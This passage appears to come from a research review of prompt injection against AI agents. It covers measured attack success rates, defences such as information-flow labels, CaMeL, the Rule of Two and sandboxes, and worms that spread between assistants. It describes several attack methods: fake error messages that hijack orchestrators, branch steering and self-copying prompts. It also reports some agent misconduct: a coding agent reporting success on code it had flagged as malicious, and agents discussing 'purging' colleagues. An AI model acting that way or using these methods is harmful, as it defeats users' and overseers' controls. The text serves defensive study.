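Some recent tests recorded no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, recorded no successes in 140 attempts with handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and calculated that the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. The same calculation gives 2.8% for the 129 Opus 5 scenarios. Both upper limits apply only to attacks like those tested. Saban argues that the 42–98% success rates in earlier papers came largely from attack text that an automated system had refined by trial and error, which Saban's own attacks did not use.

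### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A success rate of 0.5% sounds low, but over 100 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Tests that allow several attempts at each scenario show how reliable this formula is. The table compares its predictions with measurements from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and TechFeed.

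| Model and test | Success in 1 attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no filters | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

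The formula overestimates the risk in every row, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an agent is immune in 90 scenarios out of 100 and has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt in the other ten. The average is still 0.5% per attempt. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the ten weak ones, so the overall success rate is about 10%, while the formula predicts 39%.

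Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker starts with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt and doubles it after every 25 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 85%. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and reused it. The real figure could therefore be well below or above 39%.

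For attacks on many people at once, the expected number of victims matters more. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, five will succeed on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence only changes how the successes are distributed. An email that exploits a shared weakness may compromise hundreds of agents, while most other emails compromise none.

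Testers should report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. Reflection reported both for its model Beam. Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts in each scenario, and 85 of the scenarios were built from realistic coding and personal-assistant sessions. Individual injections rarely worked, but a persistent attacker could still find one that did in most scenarios.

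### Defences that act on the model or its input

Developers can train a model to resist injections by showing it many examples in which a web page or email contains a stray instruction, and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. The instruction hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 extends this by teaching the model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over any in retrieved text. Testers run the same attacks before and after training, and check that the model still does ordinary work well.

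Such training can protect against some kinds of attack but not others. Saban varied the standing instructions given to the two models and concluded that their resistance in the browser came from training. In a coding test, however, the same models obeyed hostile instructions contained in skills up to 100% of the time. He suggests that developers have trained models most heavily against attacks through web pages. In Gray Swan's competition, which included 13 models, attacks succeeded more often against SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injections, than against the Claude and GPT models.

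A cheaper defence changes the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. Reflection adds a short policy to the developer's instructions, telling the agent to treat tool results as data and to ignore any commands in them. The company tested each model with and without the policy:

| Model | AgentDojo tasks, no policy | AgentDojo tasks, with policy | AgentDyn tasks, no policy | AgentDyn tasks, with policy |
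|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The policy did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. Across all eleven models, the share completed changed by between −5.2 and +6.6 percentage points. The AgentDyn set has only 60 such tasks, so a five-point change there is three tasks. Reflection limits its claim to the one fixed message it used. That caution is necessary because *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences that looked strong against fixed attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them.

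Detectors are separate models or programs that look for injections in incoming content, or for suspicious actions in the agent's output, and block what they find. Testers need to know how often a detector misses attacks and how often it blocks harmless material. If one email in 10,000 contains an injection, a detector that catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary mail will raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack, and staff may soon switch it off.

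A detector's value ultimately depends on how often attacks still succeed with it in place. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.6 operating a screen from 78.6% to 57.1% after 200 attempts, which is still above half. A detector can also change which model handles a request. When one blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the product can pass the request to the older Opus 4.8, so Anthropic tested the two models together, as users would encounter them.

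### Poisoned memory and tool descriptions

A test of memory poisoning needs at least two sessions. The researcher has to let the agent read the hostile text, end the session, and start a new one with an innocent task that calls for the saved note. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves the text, recalls it and then acts on it:

P(success) = P(saves) × P(recalls, if saved) × P(acts, if recalled)

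If an attack has three steps, with success chances of 40%, 50% and 50%, it succeeds 10% of the time. Measuring each step separately shows the designer where to intervene. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injection could plant spyware instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT, a product people were using. However, one demonstration does not establish a success rate.

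Truong-Le and colleagues note that a deceptive tool description can affect both which tool an agent chooses and what information it passes to that tool. To measure the effect of a poisoned description, a tester should run the same task with an honest description and an altered one. For example, if the agent picks the attacker's tool 20% of the time with the honest description and 70% with the altered one, the poisoning accounts for 50 percentage points. Without the honest version, the tester would attribute all 70 to the poisoning.

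Success rates were low in Gray Swan's competition with 13 models, but they are weak evidence about agents that keep notes or install new tools. Participants could alter only content such as messages, files and web pages, and the agent had to act at once. Saban's results for skills give some reason to expect higher success rates against such agents. An agent can reasonably ignore every command in a web page, but it has to follow some of the text in a skill or tool description to use it. A policy of treating outside text as data, like Reflection's, does not help the agent decide which of those instructions are legitimate.

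## System designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

Training, markers and detectors make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but they cannot guarantee it never will. A designer can instead assume the model will sometimes be fooled, and restrict what it can do when that happens. The evidence for this approach is mainly reasoning and proof. Benchmarks check the proofs and measure how many ordinary tasks the restricted agents still complete.

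*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, compares the model with a program on a computer. An operating system checks each request a program makes, such as a request to open a protected file, and refuses those that break its rules, whether the program is faulty, malicious or hijacked. The paper proposes a similar check for agents, in which ordinary software outside the model, called a reference monitor, would compare every action with a written policy before the action takes effect.

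Researchers have tried for over a decade to make image classifiers resist altered pictures, and attackers keep getting past the defences. This is one reason to limit what a deceived agent can do. Another is that a test covers only the attacks tried, while a rule enforced outside the model also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided that the rule forbids the right things, the monitor works, and no action can bypass it.

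The paper also examines eleven documented attacks on products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, and finds that in each one information flowed somewhere it should not have. This judgement was made after the attacks, and it does not establish that the proposed controls would have left those products as useful.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, enforces rules about where information may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

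The software first labels each piece of data by its source. One part of the label records whether the source is trusted, and another records who may read the data. When an operation combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result takes the stricter label in each respect:

label(result) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ is called a join. Trusted data joined with untrusted data gives an untrusted result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A language model mixes everything in its input, so the software must treat any output as if it depended on all of that input.

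Before each tool call, the monitor compares the labels with the policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use a rule for tools that send data out, which amounts to this:

allow send(R, d) if the decision is trusted, or if every recipient in R may read d

A decision is trusted if the model had no untrusted data in its input when it chose the call, and if no important detail of the call, such as the recipient, came from untrusted data.

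Suppose an employee asks the office agent to summarise an email from a stranger. The email contains an instruction to forward a confidential contract to a new address. Only the employee and the firm's lawyer may read the contract.

| Step | Trust label of the session | Who may read its contents | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for a summary | Trusted | Anyone | None needed |
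| The agent reads the email | Untrusted | Anyone | Allows it |
| The deceived model opens the contract | Untrusted | Employee and lawyer | Allows it, because nothing leaves the firm |
| The model tries to send the contract to the new address | Untrusted | Employee and lawyer | Blocks it |

The last step fails both conditions. Untrusted text was present when the model decided to send, and the new recipient is not allowed to read the contract. The monitor therefore blocks the message without recognising the email as an attack, which it has no means of doing. If a real client had moved and sent the same email, the labels would be identical and the monitor would block that message too, until the employee approved the address. The monitor would also let the deceived agent send the contract to the lawyer, who is allowed to read it.

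In this simple version, one email makes the whole session untrusted, and the agent can then do little without approval. FIDES postpones this by storing untrusted text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing what it contains. If the planning model needs a fact from the text, it can ask a separate model for an answer in a fixed format, or open the variable and accept the restrictions. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but with the policy checks off it let practical attacks through, as did the other designs that Costa and colleagues tested.

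### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from reading more strictly. It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern the software developer Simon Willison described in 2023. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program to do the job. A second, quarantined model reads emails and web pages, but has no tools and can only return values. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how the interpreter stores the returned values in labelled variables and applies policies whenever the program calls a tool.

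For the stranger's email, the program would amount to three lines:

1. email = read the newest message
2. summary = ask the quarantined model to summarise email
3. show summary to the employee

The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The planner finished its program before any model read the email, and that program has no step that sends anything. The attack therefore fails before there is a forbidden action for the monitor to block.

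*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, but cannot add a new one.

This guarantee does not cover the values that pass through the plan. If the employee says "send the contract to the address in the client's latest email", the program must include a step that sends the contract, and a forged email can supply the attacker's address. The program then runs as written and sends the contract to the attacker, unless a policy on the recipient blocks it. The policy can do so because the address came from untrusted data and its owner is not among the contract's permitted readers.

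The separation reduces the number of tasks that agents complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent delegated work to four others. Running CaMeL in every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They applied no policies on values, and such policies can reduce performance further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

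Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues saw arose because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can make another lookup when it finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for it. In some runs, a helper agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued with the wrong figures.

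### What the guarantee leaves open

Suppose the stranger's email contains no request, only the false statement that a client has accepted a higher price. The quarantined model includes this in its summary, the program runs its three lines, and the policy rightly lets the employee read the result. The employee then sends an invoice for the wrong amount. The employee had asked for every action, so neither the plan nor the labels give the monitor a reason to intervene. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models injections against dual-model designs as able only to corrupt an answer, but a wrong answer may be all the attacker wants. A screen that marked the price as coming from an outside email would help, though the employee would still have to check the price.

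False information can also steer the agent. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it writes a long program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice to dismiss. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can then lead the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their attacks also got past a second model that checked the first model's reading of the screen.

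*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a system called COBRA, which sets limits in advance on what each branch may do and checks the agent's web requests and tool calls against them. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases from four published benchmarks.

Other successors fix flaws in how labels are tracked. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information that a program reveals by *not* doing something. For example, a program might mark every customer as rich, then remove the mark if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the removal never runs, so CaMeL leaves the mark labelled as public even though it reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels track such flows. Their agent completed about as many banking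 tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent pasted a summary of the database into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers' successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. The average attack success rate on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The rate for GPT-5.5 was also zero without either protection, so for the strongest models the case for multi-CaMeL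 depends more on the reasoning behind its design than on this test.

### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Few developers will build a complete label-tracking system, and many products need only part of one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs for agents with limited jobs that achieve this at least in part.

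| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from preset actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice through the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Alter the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Have the hostile document misclassified |
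| Dual LLM | The planner handles outside data only as variables it cannot read | Corrupt the value in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the search made before the removal |

The right design pattern depends on the task. To collect invoices from a folder, a developer could use map-reduce, in which a separate model checks each file to see whether it is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file is wrongly included. An assistant that drafts email replies has to produce free text, so a fixed plan leaves the body of the reply open to tampering. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only one of the six patterns, the dual LLM, to their software engineering agent.

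Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The office agent has all three. The firm could let it read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or keep it away from confidential files, which removes B. A list of approved recipients would limit C.

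The rule can be seen as a coarse form of information-flow control, with one label for a whole session instead of one for each piece of data. This makes it easy to apply when sketching a design, but it also forbids some harmless combinations. Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The rule does not address misinformation in the agent's answers. Checking each agent in a team separately is also not enough. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team in which no single agent has all three properties, but untrusted text and private data both reach an agent that can act on them.

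### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary application, because an agent needs different permissions for each request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that software outside the model assemble a list of tools for each task, so that the model cannot gain access to a tool by naming it. The list for a research task might include search and note-taking but leave out messaging and passwords.

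A monitor can also withdraw an agent's permissions during a task. Dongol proved that this limits leaks if the monitor acts when the agent first reads untrusted content and permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The attacker then learns nothing that the same agent would not also have revealed if its model never obeyed outside text. The proof assumes that the agent follows a plan fixed in advance and that each injection triggers a single call. It excludes some tools whose replies depend on what the agent asks, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

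To protect all private information, the office agent must lose its sending tool before it reads the email. If it loses the tool only after reading both the email and the contract, the injection can make it send the contract out first. Withdrawing the tool between the two protects the contract, but not private information the agent already remembers. Without the tool, the agent also cannot reply to the email. Dongol's criterion does not measure that loss, so a monitor that refused everything would satisfy it.

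A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses software can reach. According to *AgentSpy* (2026), the sandboxes of current coding agents normally let the agent write inside its project folder but restrict writing elsewhere and network access. They can therefore stop a hostile skill's code from sending out stolen passwords. However, a sandbox has little information about what data means. It can detect that a program is contacting the mail server, but it usually cannot distinguish a lunch menu from a confidential contract in the attachment.

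Sandboxes also fail when their rules leave a gap. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many network commands but exempted one that seemed harmless. An attack described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* used that command to leak secrets.

### Human approval

Most of these designs ask a person to decide the cases they cannot. How much protection this gives depends on what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, approves a reply to an email, which permits the next use of the sending tool. A hijacked model can use that permission first and send private data instead. If Alice approves the exact message, the monitor rejects any other. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data matched her reply, but this reveals far less.

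*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises showing the reviewer the action, its target and details, the evidence behind it and its likely side effects. For the contract, the screen should display the full address and state that the address came from an outside email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a vigilant reviewer can miss data hidden in characters the screen does not display.

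There is little evidence on approval fatigue among people who supervise agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues name "confirmation fatigue" as a weakness of existing products. Kolluri and colleagues measured how often an agent has to ask for approval. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when planning, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. They assumed that people would approve the requests in successful runs, so the results do not show whether fewer requests lead to better decisions.

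Prudentia avoids some approval requests by asking the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks a planted eleventh job, the agent will treat it as trusted too.

### The cost in flexibility

Critics of strict designs object that people want agents because agents can adapt to what they find. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which favours such designs, concedes much of this. An agent may have to learn how to use a service from its online documentation, which means following instructions written by a stranger. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, where no planner can list the steps without first reading the tasks.

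Isolating an agent can greatly reduce its performance on computer-use tasks. Foerster and colleagues report that their isolated agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models in tests. This counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. A single attempt succeeded 28% of the time on the same 109 tasks.

Defenders of these designs reply that many jobs need less adaptation than they seem to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of steps should depend on untrusted data. Foerster and colleagues found that planners could foresee much of what would appear on a screen, and they expect better models to foresee more. The two strongest models had smaller losses in the maintenance tasks, which fits that expectation. But Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark tasks may be more predictable than real work.

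Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents is unfair. It counts only the tasks the protected agent completes without human help, but lets the unprotected agent take risky actions freely. Real products require the user's approval before many of those actions. If both agents may ask for approval, the protected one can complete as many tasks while interrupting the user less.

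Some newer designs let a little outside information through. FIDES lets its planner look at results as it works, but in the computer-use tests this multiplied token use by 29.6, compared with 1.88 for the CaMeL version. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores untrusted material and passes short hints to another that holds the permissions. A hint can still be false, so the size limit reduces the attacker's influence but does not remove it.

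Deciding what the policy should allow is harder. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that whether an action is legitimate depends on who asked for it, who receives the result, whose data it involves, what kind of action it is and under what authority it takes place. A fixed rule accounts for only some of these factors. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that users often describe their tasks too vaguely for software to derive a precise policy. If a language model fills the gaps, the protection again depends on a model's judgement. In the contract case, the labels show that the new address came from an outside email, but someone still has to ask the client whether it is genuine.

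## Experiments on groups of agents

If the firm adds a payment agent that takes instructions from the office agent, a stranger's text can reach the payment agent as a message from the office agent, as with the travel assistant. Only 4 of the 98 sources that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed are mainly about attacks between agents.

### What changes when agents instruct one another

The payment agent normally has good reason to obey the office agent, so an attacker who deceives the office agent can use its authority to direct the payment agent. Shared memory creates the same risk between agents that never message each other, because one can save a false note that another reads days later.

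Delegation also removes context. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when one agent chooses the details of a tool call and another makes the call, the second often lacks the information to check those details. If the first agent picks the wrong customer number, the second will open the wrong account without noticing.

A group of agents can also do harm through steps that each look harmless. One agent reads a customer list, another turns it into a file and a third uploads the file. Each is doing its usual job, and only someone who sees the whole sequence can spot the theft. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that list three tools for one agent and four for another, while the combined job uses eleven.

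### Self-replicating prompts in 2024

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi named their 2024 attack Morris II after a 1988 internet worm. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe the attack's setting as a simulated company whose email assistants looked up old messages when writing new ones. A planted prompt made an assistant copy the prompt into its outgoing mail, along with confidential data. The attack's success depended on the model and the retrieval settings.

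*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested chains of GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 agents, in which a document reader passed its work to others, such as a summariser, an editor and a writer. For scams, malware links and false content, an attack succeeded if the last agent gave the user the harmful output without revealing the prompt that caused it. The control was a prompt that had the first agent pass on an instruction but did not copy itself any further.

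When all agents could see the full message history, the self-copying prompt's success rate was 14% higher than the control's with GPT-4o and 209% higher with GPT-3.5. The control did slightly better at data theft in longer chains, probably because copying the prompt gave each agent an extra task at which it could fail. When agents saw only part of the history, the control rarely got past the second agent.

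Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that chatted in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The malicious prompt reached all 10 agents in the smallest town in about five rounds and all 50 in the largest in about eleven. It also manipulated the model that rated the importance of memories into giving it the top rating. Without this manipulation, agents stopped recalling the prompt and it died out after three rounds.

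### Hijacked orchestrators

Many groups of agents have an orchestrator, an agent that decides which of the others acts next and relies on their reports, including reports of errors. Triedman and colleagues exploited this with web pages and files containing text that imitated an error message and gave a false remedy. The agent that read the text passed the fake error to the orchestrator, which then told another agent to run the attacker's code.

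The researchers tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models. The standard AutoGen group had five agents. An attack counted as a success only if the group reached the point of running the attacker's script. The researchers ran each combination of settings ten times.

In the main web test, average success rates ranged from 45% to 64% across the five orchestrator set-ups. Three injection templates from earlier research succeeded 0–1% of the time. As a further control, the researchers had users ask for the malicious code directly. GPT-4o refused 72% of these requests and never ran the code, yet groups built on GPT-4o ran it in 58–90% of the hijacking trials. In some runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to be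 run.

The comparison with earlier templates probably overstates how different this attack is. It is still a form of indirect prompt injection, and the researchers wrote its text for these systems, while the templates were generic. The models are also two generations old. The refusals are more informative because they show that testing each agent separately can miss what the group will do.

### A malicious member, network shape and collusion

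In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed one malicious agent in a team of six that shared a coding project. The agent's standing instructions gave it a belief and a drive to spread that belief, and it could only send messages. After 30 turns, a language model scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, for clearly advocating the belief, counted as infection.

A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily, and they spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents too.

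The network's layout also affected how far the beliefs spread. When the malicious agent could message only one colleague, who could message the rest, few agents beyond that colleague took up the belief. However, the researchers had refined the beliefs by trial and error in a layout where the malicious agent could message everyone, so an attacker who prepared for the more restricted layout might do better.

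The experiment also produced some collusion. Gemini agents that had adopted a harmful belief often discussed converting, isolating or "purging" colleagues that had not, and some of these discussions were between agents that had started without the belief. They acted on these ideas less often than they discussed them. Some planted files to preserve the belief, but the agents went as far as sending commands to an outside network service in only one of 20 trials. The first agent had been instructed to recruit others, so the result does not show that agents collude unprompted. However, agents did cooperate in a real attack, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

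### Worms among personal assistants

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked copies of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, on an isolated network. They ran 2,250 trials with five models, delivering the attack through a web page, a skill or a direct message. A trial succeeded only if the hostile text entered the assistant's configuration file, took effect after a restart and then appeared in the assistant's reply to an ordinary message, where other agents could read it.

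The overall success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Skills worked best, at 82%. The attacking agent had up to three attempts at each victim, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt. This persistence raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

Assistants can infect each other through shared files, without exchanging messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who each had a private assistant and shared ordinary files such as reports. A hostile file planted a goal in one assistant's memory, and the assistant wrote the goal into the next file it produced. The goals ranged from a favourite soft drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software. An assistant was "goal-infected" if it remembered the goal, and "fully infected" if it also remembered how to pass it on. The researchers developed the attack on 12 simulated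 workplaces and households, then tested it on 36 new ones with 3 to 12 assistants each. They also ran three larger simulations with 30 assistants and three hostile files.

| Model | Goal-infected, small groups | Fully infected, small groups | Goal-infected, groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 90–100% |
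| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 90–100% |

Goals that involved dangerous actions spread somewhat less, reaching 27% of Luna assistants in the small groups. The attack also required the assistants to upload files to the attacker's server, which restored any damaged wording. Finding a version that worked on Luna took 4,002 trial runs but less than $200 in fees for the target model. The researchers stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, before it met their standard for success.

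### A simple model of spread

Suppose each compromised agent messages k others once, and each message compromises its recipient with probability p. The average number of new victims per compromised agent is:

R = kp

If one agent is compromised at the start, the expected number of new victims in round n is Rⁿ, which shrinks each round if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1.

| | k = 10, p = 0.05 | k = 30, p = 0.05 |
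|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| New victims in round 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Round 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| Round 10 | 0.001 | 58 |

The two cases differ only in how many agents each agent contacts; the model is equally easy to deceive in both. With k = 10 (R = 0.5), the expected total is two compromised agents, including the first. With k = 30 (R = 1.5), the attack can grow until it runs out of targets. Chance still matters in the early rounds. About 40% of outbreaks die out even at R = 1.5, because the first few compromised agents happen to compromise no others. At R = 0.5, the first agent has a 40% chance of compromising at least one other.

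In the model, every message reaches a new, clean agent, p never changes, attempts are independent and nobody repairs a compromised agent. Zhang and colleagues used a version with repair to project an outbreak among 40,000 assistants, each with five contacts per cycle. Infection settled at 95–97% of the population if owners cleaned 5% of infected assistants in each cycle, and at 37–58% if they cleaned half. These figures are more useful for comparing repair rates than for forecasting, because the researchers assumed that infected assistants mixed evenly with everyone else and kept the success rates measured in a quiet test channel.

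### Where real groups break the assumptions

In the 30-assistant simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. Those infected later spread it to only 0.4 to 0.9 others, because fewer targets remained. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, because an infected file could spread only when someone's work required another assistant to read it.

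Contacts are also uneven. In the same simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. An average R can therefore hide the effect of a single document that every assistant reads. An outbreak can also stall and restart, because cleaning an assistant's memory leaves the infected files in circulation.

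The message may change as it passes between agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed beliefs along chains of up to ten agents and found that many kept spreading after losing most of their original content. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which stopped at five hops, an attack that agents had to retype lasted 3.0 hops on average, compared with 4.8 for one stored in a skill.

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption when all the agents run the same model. An average p of 5% may mean that one wording in twenty deceives every copy and the rest deceive none. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster, and that shared causes, repeated contacts and limited capacity can shift the threshold away from R = 1.

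### Defences for messages and memory

Authentication proves which agent sent a message, so it stops an outsider from posing as the office agent, but it does not show whether someone has deceived that agent. Every message in the orchestrator attacks came from a genuine member of the group. Zhang and colleagues found that 29 of 36 OpenClaw configurations that users had backed up online required authentication. This would not have stopped their worm, which acts inside sessions that are already authenticated.

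Labels can record that a request originated in a stranger's email, if every handover preserves them. Lee and Tiwari tried the simplest form, a text tag naming the agent that wrote each message. The tag alone reduced attack success by only 5%. Combined with a symbol marking text from other agents, it stopped every attack they tried. However, they did not test automatically generated attacks, which have beaten similar defences. When software enforces the labels, as in multi-CaMeL, they do not depend on the model following them.

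Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, apply enforced labels to stored files. They observe that a persistent worm needs three events in order: an agent saves hostile text, a model later reads it, and the agent then takes a high-risk action. Their design keeps the label on the saved text and withdraws risky permissions after a model reads untrusted material. They prove that a worm cannot complete the sequence while these rules hold. As with CaMeL, false information can still get through.

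Separate memories offer limited protection. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had them, but the attack spread through files. Checking what enters memory looks more promising. A classifier that checked whether a stored instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user flagged all 104 infected memories from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 legitimate instructions. An earlier version of this check usually missed false beliefs that came without instructions.

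Zhang and colleagues compared two controls built into OpenClaw. Restricting which commands an assistant could run stopped the hostile commands, but the worm's text still entered 75% of configuration files and spread in 70% of trials. A sandbox that discarded file changes at the end of each session stopped the worm completely, but it would presumably also discard notes that the owner wanted to keep.

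Written warnings gave mixed results. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. The most specific security rules reduced the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' worm only from 65% to 37%. One reason is that the worm's text was in the same trusted file as the rules, and the model often followed whichever gave more concrete steps.

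### Voting and limits on fan-out

A group can require several agents to agree before it acts. If three agents each make a wrong decision with probability e, and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong with probability:

3e²(1 − e) + e³

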